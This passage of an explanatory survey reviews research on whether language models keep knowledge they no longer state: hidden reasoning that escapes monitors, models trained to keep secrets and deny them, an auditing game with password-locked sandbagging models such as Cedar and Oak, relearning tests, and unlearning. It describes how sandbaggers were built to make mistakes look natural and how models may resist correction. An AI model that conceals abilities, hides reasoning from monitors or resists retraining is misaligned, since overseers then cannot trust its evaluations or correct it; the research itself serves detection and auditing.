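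Visible reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve harder problems without written reasoning and are better at leaving out specified content when instructed to. A newer model may therefore have used a fact that doesn't appear in its reasoning.

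### Comparing the probabilities of true and false statements

Researchers can also test a model without having it write an answer. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, measured how probable Qwen3-8B-Base found 31 true statements about politically sensitive subjects in China, each competing with false alternatives. The margin for each statement was

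margin = log P(true statement) − log P(most probable false statement)

A positive margin means the model gives the true statement a higher probability than any of the false ones. This margin adds up the log probabilities of every token in a statement, whereas the earlier logit margin compared two one-word answers.

Sanchez sorted the statements into four levels, from neutral to provocative. The neutral Tiananmen statement was that the government deployed military forces against civilian protesters in 1989. Its margin was +17.96, so the model assigned it about 60 million times the probability of the best false alternative. The provocative statement was that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China. Its margin was −17.56, so the model assigned the best false alternative about 40 million times the probability of the true statement.

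The true statement scored higher for eight of the nine neutral facts but for only six of the 22 others. Sanchez concludes that the model has the knowledge but suppresses it as the framing becomes more critical. The margins for individual topics are less regular, as these examples show.

| Topic | Neutral | Pointed | Accusatory | Provocative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | +17.96 | +6.88 | +12.22 | −17.56 |
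| Xinjiang | +6.92 | +9.13 | −12.55 | −1.01 |
| Xi Jinping | +2.91 | −13.35 | +10.77 | Not tested |
| COVID | −9.77 | −9.89 | +1.28 | Not tested |
| Taiwan | +3.58 | −7.30 | −8.51 | +2.11 |

The main problem is that each level states a different fact. A model could have learned that soldiers confronted protesters in 1989 without learning much about how China censors the subject today. Testing the effect of framing would require stating the same fact in both neutral and provocative language. In the Tiananmen examples, each true statement was also ranked against three false ones, so a model with no relevant knowledge might rank the truth first about a quarter of the time. If the other comparisons had the same design, six out of 22 is about what chance would produce.

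The margins also depend on length and wording, because every extra word lowers a statement's total probability. If each word had a probability of one in ten, three extra words would lower the margin by about 7 points. Two of the false alternatives were two or three words shorter than the provocative true statement about Tiananmen. But length is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because the neutral true statement was at least as long as its false alternatives and still scored much higher.

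Sanchez attributes the negative margins to alignment training, but Qwen3-8B-Base is a base model and has had none. It may have learned the official accounts from its original training text, or the false alternatives may resemble more common kinds of sentence. Casademunt and colleagues tested only assistant models, so their results also do not show how much of the censorship came from post-training.

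Sanchez also trained a small add-on that changed the model's internal state just before it predicted the next word. The add-on learned all 15 facts it was trained on, and in models of three sizes it ranked the truth first for an average of 11% to 39% of the 16 remaining facts. It is unclear whether the add-on helped with those remaining facts, because the paper gives two starting rates for Qwen3-8B-Base, 45% for all 31 facts and about 6.5% for the facts left out of training.

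### What it means to say the model knows

The claim that a censored model "knows" the truth depends on the definition of knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if any of three conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement.
- The model states it with high probability once the pressure to say the opposite is gone.
- The model did well on training text that it could only have predicted well by learning that the statement is true.

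One correct answer in ten would not meet the second condition, though it may show that the model has stored the information. Showing the model truthful examples made some facts appear much more often in its answers, which is better evidence, at least for those facts. If a base model with no censorship training still finds the false alternative about Tiananmen more probable than the true one, there may be no pressure to remove, and the second condition gives no reason to say that the model believes the truth. Researchers therefore have to establish whether a model knows each fact separately, because a model that knows about the 1989 crackdown may not know about later censorship.

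A model can also learn both the official account and accounts that contradict it, then produce whichever fits the context. Getting the model to produce a contradicting account shows that it has learned that account, but not that it represents that account as true and the official one as false. The tests in which models judged their own answers are more relevant to this question, because the models had to label the official account as inaccurate. But a model that had only learned which claims critics dispute could pass those tests too.

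## Tests on models trained to keep a secret

Researchers do not have to find out what a model has learned if they train the content into it themselves. A model trained to have a known trait is called a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

Because the researchers know what the model is hiding, they can check whether a recovery method finds the secret, misses it, or reports one that isn't there. They also need to test the method on models without a secret to see how often it raises a false alarm, because a method that reported a secret in every model would never miss one.

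### A word, an instruction and a gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word does not appear in the training examples, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
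- The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal what the instruction says.
- The third answers as if the user were a woman, or in another version a man. For example, it gives the recommended iron intake for that gender, but claims not to know the user's gender.

Only the first and third families store the secret in their weights. The second reads it in the prompt each time.

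To score a recovery method, the researchers used a small language model as an auditor. They gave it the type of secret to look for, one question, and the secret-keeping model's reply, and had it guess the secret. They then added the method's output and had it guess again. The method's score was the improvement in the guess.

Some of the questions were ordinary ones whose replies could give the secret away. From the hints alone, the auditor named the secret word 42% of the time. Three methods that translate activations into lists of words each raised this to about 85%. When the researchers applied the same methods to the original model, which had no secret, the auditor's success fell to between 9% and 30%. The useful information therefore came from training the model to keep a secret, not from the methods.

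Other questions asked for the secret directly, and the models usually refused to answer. The table shows the auditor's success on these direct questions. The score for the hidden instruction is how closely the best of five guesses matched the truth. For gender, random guessing would score 50%.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 1% | 13% | 50% |
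| Best of four methods that read activations | 4% | 52% | 87% |
| Replies after adding random noise to activations | 1% | 17% | 57% |
| Model's continuation of a partly written reply | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| Model's continuation of a partly written user message | 7% | 97% | 98% |

Having the model continue text that someone else had started worked almost perfectly for two of the families. Reading activations also helped, but the best method differed by family, so an auditor who had to choose one in advance would do worse than the results in the second row.

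Cywiński and colleagues think activations revealed less on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. Likewise, if a probe finds no sign of an answer during an ordinary refusal, the answer may still be in the weights.

The secret word was the hardest to recover. *Activation Oracles* (2025) later trained a language model to describe activations in words and tested it on the same kind of models. It identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

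### An auditing game

In the secret-keeping tests, the auditor knew that the model had a secret. A real auditor also has to decide whether there is anything to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with two teams of researchers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where *sandbagging* means concealing an ability during a test.

The first team prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these models still had the ability. The second team did not know the password or how the models had been trained, and had to estimate the probability that each one was sandbagging. To win, it had to give every sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%.

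In a trial game, the second team had 40 person-hours to examine two sandbaggers and three benign models. It gave one sandbagger a 91% probability of sandbagging. This model had learned from the answers of another model instructed to make mistakes, and some of its errors looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when asked for two. The team missed the other sandbagger, which had learned to copy the genuine mistakes of weaker models, and gave it 49%. The benign models received 15% to 30%, so there were no false alarms.

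For the final game, the first team made detection harder. It trained one sandbagger, Cedar, to match the word probabilities of a much smaller model, so that its mistakes would look natural. Another sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on computer security exercises. The first team also gave some models odd but harmless habits. The second team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them.

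| Model | What it was | Estimated probability of sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on security exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

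The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model benign would have been correct for three of the five. After the first phase, the team even wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. The team's correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the results it found most suspicious came from a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging.

Much of the team's early evidence came from changing the prompt and looking for surprising improvements, but benign models often improved as much as sandbaggers. Linear probes for deception did better, giving Cedar high scores on many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not fully trust them.

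### Recovering an ability without detecting sandbagging

The team was much more reliable at restoring hidden abilities through training than at detecting them. It trained each model on a single correct answer from a test, then measured the model's score on that test. It had no time to do this with Yew. Cedar's scores rose above those it achieved with the password. The team also ran out of time to try this with Oak on the security exercises, but researchers who knew the answers later found that the training would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

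Training Cedar on one test usually improved its results on others, but Oak had to be trained on the same test to improve. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests reduced refusals to nearly zero without improving either sandbagger's results. The smaller censored Qwen model likewise refused less without revealing more of the hidden content.

Even the successful training was a poor way to detect sandbagging, because it also improved the performance of some benign models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the team convinced that it was sandbagging. An auditor looking for concealment needs to know whether a model was hiding its ability or just underusing it, but someone who only wants to measure its full ability doesn't. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging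 before testing dangerous abilities, while work on detection continues.

### What success and failure prove

A failed recovery is much weaker evidence about what a model represents than a successful one. For example, the methods in the table rarely recovered the secret word, but the model often gave the right answer when Cywiński and colleagues asked for the word in another language and had the model continue a partly written reply. Neither step worked well alone. The researchers suggest that training had mainly suppressed the English word and left the concept and its translations available.

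Small changes in wording can also matter. In early tests on the gender models, success rates ranged from 45% to 88% across ten wordings of the reply's opening. A researcher who tried only one of the worse openings could have concluded that the model had no information about gender.

An auditor can calculate how little failing to find a secret proves. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding a particular word, and uses a method that never raises false alarms.

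| Chance that the method finds a word that is there | Probability that the word is there after one failure |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.5 × 0.93 ÷ (0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5) ≈ 48% |
| 95% | 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 5% |

If the strong method finds no secret, that is good evidence, though not proof, that the model has none, but the same result from the weak method is almost no evidence. Repeating the weak method helps only if the attempts don't all fail for the same reason, as they might if training had suppressed one particular word.

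Successfully recovering hidden content proves that the model already had it only if the method could not have supplied it and a lucky guess is unlikely. Naming the word "gold" meets this standard much better than naming one of two genders. Training on a single answer to a science question also cannot teach a model the rest of the subject. In the auditing game, however, one test was noughts and crosses against an opponent that always played the same way. The training example contained a winning sequence of moves, so a model could score nearly 100% by copying it. Oak's gain of 35 points should also be interpreted cautiously, because the password raised its score by only 13.

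A model's confession can also be false. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests, in each of 56 models. When they shifted the models' activations towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. An AI investigator with access to these answers identified the planted behaviour in 22% of attempts, compared with 36% when it could only chat with the model normally.

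### Whether planted secrets are too easy to find

These studies measured success rates on planted secrets. Applying those rates to an ordinary assistant assumes that anything it withholds is about as hard to find. The main objection to this assumption is that planted secrets are narrow and recently added, while ordinary post-training covers many subjects and may have wider effects.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 model organisms, including six that hid a secret word. They ran each model and its original version on the first few words of unrelated web pages, then compared the activations. The differences alone often revealed what the training had been about. An AI investigator given this information identified the general subject for 91% of the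 organisms after asking each a few questions. The best investigator without it identified 39%, despite asking ten times as many questions.

Training a model to be a general assistant left little or no such trace. Minder and colleagues suggest that the traces are a form of overfitting that occurs because every example in a narrow training set shares the same theme. Mixing in unrelated text greatly reduced the traces, although some models then learned the planted facts less well.

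Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an early draft. They had trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations, and reading activations was unrealistically effective on the word models. They retrained both families with ten times as much unrelated material as secret material, and the results above come from the retrained models. They acknowledge that their secrets came from a single round of imitation training, and that secrets arising in a longer process might be more spread out and harder to recover.

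*AuditBench* shows how much the planting method matters. Some of its models learned a behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. All of them were then trained not to confess, in one of two ways. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest combination of planting method and training against confessing, and 22% on the hardest, where most tools did worse than ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a tool on many kinds of model organism, and they concede that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be even harder to find.

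Concealment that researchers train into a model can also be harder to detect than concealment that develops on its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models had learned directly when to underperform. A model without such training might have to reason about it in writing, where an auditor could read it. But they warn that their success in restoring abilities through training may not carry over to models that sandbag to protect a goal, because such models might resist the training or perform well only during it.

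Newer studies test more kinds of planted concealment. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a recovery method on five kinds of sandbagging model, including one that learned to underperform through reinforcement learning. The method reached its limit on a model hardened by altering how it represented the hidden ability. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues told four models to answer either correctly or badly, then switched off the internal components whose connections changed most between the two conditions. This restored more of the hidden ability than switching off random components, and it lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points.

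Both methods start by comparing a model's honest and dishonest behaviour. An auditor who could already make the model answer honestly would know it had the ability. These studies are therefore more useful for understanding how suppression works inside a model than for finding a secret nobody suspects.

Politically censored models provide a check on this work because their developers did not design the concealment for an experiment. Casademunt and colleagues found that having these models continue a partly written reply was also among the most effective methods they tried, so the method's success does not depend entirely on how researchers plant secrets. However, researchers have no password to confirm what a censored model knows, and no otherwise identical uncensored version on which to measure false alarms.

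## Whether suppressed behaviour returns after further training

Researchers who have no password to confirm what a model has kept can use a *relearning test*, which compares how quickly the model regains missing content with how quickly a similar model learns it for the first time. Suppose an assistant that no longer gives the daily caffeine limit starts giving it again after 20 training steps, while a similar model that never learned the figure needs 500. The first model must have kept either the figure itself or related knowledge that makes it easier to learn.

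It is hard to find a suitable comparison model for an ordinary assistant, so Luo and colleagues invented a language, which let them control exactly what each model learned.

### A grammar with deleted rules

Every sentence in the language starts as a single symbol and expands into 16 symbols over four levels. At each level, every symbol expands into a pair. There are 24 possible symbols, and each can expand into any of six pairs, which work like synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol.

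The researchers trained a small model to predict the next symbol in such sentences. They then deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol and continued training on sentences that used only the other three. This second stage did not penalise the deleted expansions or introduce new ones.

Luo and colleagues then tracked three things separately:

- *Generation:* how often the model used a deleted rule when it wrote sentences itself.
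- *Representation:* how much the model's activations changed when the researchers replaced an expansion in a sentence with a deleted synonym. If the model still treats the two as synonyms, the activations should barely change.
- *Use in context:* how well the model predicted the next symbol when the earlier part of the sentence contained deleted rules.

The share of deleted rules in the model's own sentences quickly fell from about half to nearly zero, starting at the lowest level. Its activations still represented deleted and kept expansions as synonyms, and began to separate them only after orders of magnitude more training. At about the same time, the model also became less able to use deleted rules in context.

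In the long period between these two changes, the model could interpret the deleted rules but almost never used them in its own writing. When the researchers gave it the first half of a sentence containing deleted rules, it wrote a second half that almost always followed the kept rules. The second half usually fitted the first, so the model had interpreted the deleted rules correctly. Someone who only tried to prompt the model into using the deleted rules could have wrongly concluded that they were gone.

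### Why erasure takes longer

The two changes also depend differently on the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Writing it as η (eta), the researchers found that

steps until suppression ∝ 1 / η

steps until the representations are lost ∝ 1 / η²

They explain this by how the steps add up. With their training algorithm, each step moves a weight by roughly η. While the model is learning to avoid the deleted rules, successive steps push in the same direction, so t steps move the weight about η × t. Later steps are mostly random noise from the particular sentences in each batch, so they partly cancel out and the distance grows only as η × √t. Moving twice as far then takes four times as many steps.

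Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore makes suppression take 10 times as many steps and erasure 100 times as many. The table uses the highest and lowest learning rates in the study, but the step counts in its first row are invented.

| Learning rate | Steps until suppression | Steps until erasure | Erasure ÷ suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.00003 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

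Gentler training takes longer to hide the content, but it takes disproportionately longer to erase it.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of any symbol that was already very unlikely. The model's use of the deleted rules levelled off at a low level, but its representations of them decayed just as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. In the second, they added a constant pull towards the original weights. The model still stopped writing the deleted rules as quickly as before, but a strong enough pull preserved their representations throughout. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls the weights towards zero instead, could destroy the representations sooner.

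Preference training also often penalises departures from the old model, but the penalty in the reweighting formula applies to the probabilities of answers, not directly to the weights. It may not preserve representations in the same way.

### Relearning rules and languages

To test relearning, Luo and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in the second stage and trained them on the full grammar again. They counted the training steps until deleted rules made up 45% of expansions at a given level, close to the original 50%. For comparison, they trained a new model from random weights.

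Copies taken after suppression but before erasure relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than the new model learned them, and the advantage was largest at the top level. Copies taken after the representations had decayed had lost most of this advantage. This is what one would expect if the earlier copies still contained the rules.

The results differed for the lowest-level rules. A new model learned them within very few steps, while the suppressed model always took longer because training first had to undo the suppression. These rules would therefore have looked erased on the relearning test alone, even when they could still be found in the activations. Relearning also slowed while the representations were intact, as the deleted rules became less and less probable. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence of erasure, though these results come from a single run.

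The researchers repeated the experiment with real languages. They trained a model with about 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French, then continued training it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. After about step 100, the difference between its activations for coherent French sentences and for the same words scrambled also began to fade.

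A copy taken at step 100 recovered its French almost immediately when the researchers reintroduced the language. Copies taken at step 1,000 or later needed far more training, almost as much as a model trained only on English. That English-only model still learned French faster than a model starting from random weights, because the two languages share some structure. If the researchers had compared the later copies only with the random model, they could have mistaken the benefit of English training for French the copies had retained.

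The gap between generation and representation also appeared with English and Turkish, which have much less structure in common. The gap was less consistent in existing models. Two Qwen coding models trained to use only one style of indentation or text formatting showed a similar gap only in limited cases.

### From a toy grammar to a chat model

These experiments don't show how long a fact survives in a particular assistant. Their timings differ too much for anyone to judge from the length of post-training whether an assistant still contains a fact. In the grammar experiments, the second stage ran for up to ten times as many steps as the original training. In the bilingual model, French had become hard to relearn by step 1,000 of the second stage, after only 1% as many steps as the original training.

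Refusal training also differs from deleting rules because it teaches the model new replies, and methods such as DPO lower the probability of rejected answers. When Luo and colleagues replaced one level of the grammar with new rules instead of only deleting some, the model first lost part of its ability to predict the text, then relearned the new structure level by level. They tested only imitation training, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning produces the same two timescales.

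The grammar rules also differ from facts in that the model no longer needed the rules after the deletion. An assistant that declines to give a drug's dose may still use information about the drug in other answers, and training on those answers could help preserve that information.

### How long suppression lasts

Developers often train a model again after correcting a fault, for example to improve its reasoning. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such corrections last. The researchers mainly used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and built two model organisms.

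The first organism follows misleading cues. The researchers trained it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that an expert had chosen it. The example answers mentioned the hint and gave the option it pointed to. They trained the second organism on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as dangerous suggestions to a user who said they were bored.

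The researchers judged each correction by three criteria: how much it suppressed the behaviour at first, how well the suppression survived further training, and whether the model kept its general abilities. The third criterion matters because damaging a model's general abilities can also suppress the behaviour. One method lowered cue following in the smaller Qwen3-4B to 0.6%, but the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of the questions that included hints.

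The main measure for the cue-following organism was the *exploit rate*. This is how often a model switches to the planted wrong answer when the hint is present, counting only questions it answers correctly without the hint. GPT-OSS-20B had a rate of 26.1% before the researchers trained it to follow cues and 70.3% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitated sound reasoning on 1,000 questions with hints, lowered the rate to 5.9%.

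The researchers' own method, PEARL, lowered it to 2.0%. They saved answers in which the organism followed a hint and cut them off at random points. During reinforcement learning, they had the model continue from these partial answers as well as from a clean start, and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer. The idea is that a model that can recover halfway through a bad answer should be harder to push back into the old behaviour.

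The table shows the exploit rates after further training, with standard reinforcement learning for comparison. The last row comes from a separate test that started again from the corrected models.

| GPT-OSS-20B | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard reinforcement learning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| After correction | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After 500 more cue-following examples | 7.5% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
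| After 2,000 more cue-following examples | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |

PEARL gave the lowest rate each time, but its effect was not always the most durable. On Qwen3-4B, PEARL and ordinary fine-tuning both had rates of about 7.5% after 500 more cue-following examples, but ordinary fine-tuning had the lower rate after 2,000. He et al. suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can do well here because the cue is easy to identify, so the training examples can target it directly.

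The insecure-code organism has no such cue, so the researchers corrected it with 500 general safety examples. Before this training, a judge model rated 29.5% of its answers misaligned. The rate fell to 3.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.0% with a version of PEARL that began with a short round of imitation. The same judge supplied PEARL's rewards, but the misalignment rate after PEARL was also low when other models judged the answers.

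After training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code, the model corrected by ordinary fine-tuning had a misalignment rate of 14.8%, compared with 1.7% for the model corrected by PEARL. Training on unrelated reasoning examples did not bring the behaviour back in either model.

He and colleagues also gave the same 18,000 examples to the original model, which had not previously been trained on the insecure code, and its misalignment rate rose from 1.5% to 26.5%. The corrected model's rate rose only to 14.8%, so it picked up the behaviour more slowly than a model learning it for the first time. This suggests that the rise was not a relapse, but it does not show that the correction erased the behaviour. The safety examples may have made the model more resistant to relearning, which would hide any advantage left from its earlier training. A better comparison would be an original model with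 the same safety training but no earlier exposure to insecure code.

### Controls for apparent relapse

Tests that use unrelated training also need a control, because that training may change every model in the same way. The exploit rate of the model corrected by ordinary fine-tuning rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after training on the reasoning examples. If these examples also make an uncorrected model more likely to follow hints, some of that rise is not a return of the old behaviour.

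In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four methods to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answer with and without a hint. All four methods made the models follow hints less. They then trained the corrected models for 125 steps on harmless instructions, and did the same with the original models as a control.

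Cue following rose in every model, including the originals. On Gemma, the four methods seemed to lose between 19% and 45% of their improvement. After the researchers subtracted the original model's rise, no loss was distinguishable from zero, given the variation between training runs. The largest remaining loss on Llama was 16%, also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

For example, the original Gemma followed wrong hints of the trained kind on 49% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly, and one corrected version did so on 12%. Suppose harmless training raised both rates by 8 percentage points, to 57% and 20%. The gap between the two models would still be 37 points, so the correction would have lost nothing. Without the subtraction, the corrected model would seem to have lost 8 of its 37 points of improvement, or about 22%.

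However, the conclusion can depend on the scale. In the same example, the odds of following a hint rise by about 83% in the corrected model and 38% in the original. Gupta and colleagues also found that, on Llama, the method with the largest relapse in percentage points did not have the largest relapse in log odds.

After unrelated training, the exploit rate roughly doubled with both ordinary fine-tuning and PEARL, rising by 5.2 and 2.1 percentage points respectively. PEARL clearly left the model with less of the unwanted behaviour, but the suppression may not have been more durable, because PEARL's rate was also lower before the unrelated training.

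A correction can survive further training while the mechanism behind the behaviour remains, so the absence of a clear relapse is not evidence that the mechanism was erased. Gupta and colleagues had earlier identified a few components through which a hint influences the answer. In the corrected models, they reset these components to their values without the hint. This fixed 60–91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, while resetting random components in the same layers fixed at most 12%. The models had learned to give hints less weight, but they still used the same components when a hint misled them.

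### The elasticity theory

If suppressed behaviour returns, it may be because the original training used far more data than the training that suppressed it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a theory of *elasticity*, in which further training tends to pull a model back towards what it learned as a base model.

The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. It considers a large set of pretraining data, a smaller set of post-training data, and a very small amount of new data. As the new data grows, the model's fit to the two older sets changes in inverse proportion to their sizes:

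size of pretraining data × change in fit ≈ size of post-training data × change in fit

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the post-training data, further training should change the model's fit to the post-training data roughly 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

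The proof assumes that the responses in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. The researchers call this assumption their main theoretical limitation. The theorem also describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, whereas developers train a model on one dataset after another. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect post-training to be fragile, but it does not predict how much of a particular assistant's post-training will be undone by further training.

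Ji and colleagues tested two consequences. The first, *resistance*, is that a model should return to an earlier state more easily than it moves on to a later one. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate another's answers. Training towards the earlier version gave a lower error in every comparison, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target answers, and the earlier version's answers may just have been easier to predict.

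The second is *rebound*, meaning that a model with more post-training should fall back faster. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and ran the same test with positive and negative film reviews. Models given more of the initial training started with better scores but dropped faster and ended up lower. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. But unsafe examples directly teach unsafe answers, so a drop after such training does not by itself show a return to the base model's behaviour.

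Later work used harmless data, which makes a better test. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two assistants on sets of 3,000 examples drawn from 15,000 ordinary instructions. One set contained the examples that would change the model's weights most, and another contained examples with a moderate effect. For Qwen-2.5-7B, training on the high-impact set left the answer probabilities closer to the base model's (a KL divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 for the moderate set) and further from the original assistant's (0.25 against 0.17). Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 2.1% of the time before this training, 5.8% after training on the moderate set and 18.4% after training on the high-impact set.

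This fits the idea of a pull towards the base model, but it also shows that the drift depends on more than the amount of new data. Bach and colleagues found that the high-impact examples were often tasks with very short answers, which clash with an assistant's usual long replies. Some of the movement towards the base model may therefore be a change of format. They also found modest evidence that these examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41, and only in parts of the final layer.

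### A rebound in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account, in which the pull does not always lead back to the base model. They divide the effect of fine-tuning into a *driving force*, which comes from the new examples, and a *rebound force*, which comes from the model's current habits. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force at a given word is

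rebound = −p × A + (1 − p) × B

Here p is the probability that the model will go on to give an aligned answer, such as a suitable refusal. A is the sum of the squared next-word probabilities when the answer will be aligned, which measures how concentrated those probabilities are. B is the same measure for misaligned answers. If an aligned answer always begins with one of two equally likely words, A is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With ten equally likely words, A is 0.1.

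If p is 0.9, B is 0.1 and the aligned answer has two possible openings (A = 0.5), the rebound is −0.45 + 0.01 = −0.44, which pushes the model strongly away from alignment. With ten openings (A = 0.1), it is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. If the model is instead mostly misaligned (p = 0.1) and its misaligned answers are the repetitive ones (A = 0.1, B = 0.5), the rebound is +0.44, which pushes it back towards alignment. The theory predicts that training on less varied answers is easier to reverse, whether it made the model better or worse. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of safety training data and saw changes consistent with this. If the prediction holds for refusals, training a model on one stock refusal sentence could make its refusals less durable as well as causing more false refusals.

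The theory also predicts that suppressed alignment can return quickly. After later fine-tuning had weakened a model's safety behaviour, retraining on the safety data restored it faster than the first round had taught it. The researchers call this *rehearsal priming* and found it in safety training, misalignment that spread from narrow training, and positive or negative sentiment. A model that no longer refuses can therefore still keep traces of its refusal training.

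Both predictions depend on the assumption that training on one example affects the model's other answers in a fairly stable way throughout fine-tuning. Earlier work supports this assumption for limited fine-tuning, but the assumption is less likely to hold over very long training, as in the grammar experiments, where the representations eventually changed.

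## Knowledge deliberately removed or never taught

To tell whether an assistant has lost a fact or only stopped stating it, researchers need to know how a model behaves without that fact. Two methods aim to produce such a model. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, while *data filtering* keeps the knowledge out of the training text. Filtered models are the better reference because unlearned models often still contain what their developers tried to remove.

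### What unlearning tries to do

An unlearning method starts with a *forget set*, the text whose influence it should remove, and a *retain set*, the text the model should still know. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, write the usual objective as

minimise: forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss is typically the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model predicts the text well. In the simplest method, *gradient ascent*, the forget loss is this same loss with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly training preserves the model's other abilities and knowledge.

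The reversed loss has no lower limit, because a probability can keep shrinking towards zero. When Abitante and colleagues used gradient ascent without a retain loss, their model scored zero on both the forgotten books and the material it was meant to keep. *Negative preference optimisation*, which works like DPO with only rejected answers, is gentler because its push weakens as the forgotten text becomes less likely. At the setting Abitante and colleagues used, the push falls to about 18% of its initial strength once a passage becomes ten billion times less probable.

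Ideally, an unlearned model would behave like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone, which *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the "golden baseline". In practice, developers often check only whether the unlearned model does badly on questions about the forget set.

### Why a low score does not show erasure

A model can fail the questions used for unlearning because it has learned to avoid particular wordings. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found high error rates on those questions but much lower ones on separate questions that covered the same claims in different words.

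Indirect questions can also recover the content. A model that no longer gives the daily caffeine limit might still correctly answer that six cups of 100 milligrams each are too many. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with multi-step questions that require reasoning. For five unlearning methods, the multi-step questions recovered more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in most of the models tested.

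*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied networks so small that researchers could read their knowledge directly from the weights. The researchers trained each network to recognise several logical patterns, then made it forget one. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the network no longer detected that pattern, but the weights encoding it had barely changed direction. Further training on only the other patterns restored detection in 46% of runs. The weights moved almost straight back along the path they had taken during unlearning, so random drift does not explain the recovery.

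The researchers also trained new networks to imitate the originals using only data without the unwanted pattern. Training these networks on the other patterns never restored detection of the unwanted one within the 60 passes allowed. Learning it from examples took them a median of 17 passes, compared with 7 after gradient ascent. A model without the knowledge should behave roughly this way on a relearning test.

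### How rounding can undo unlearning

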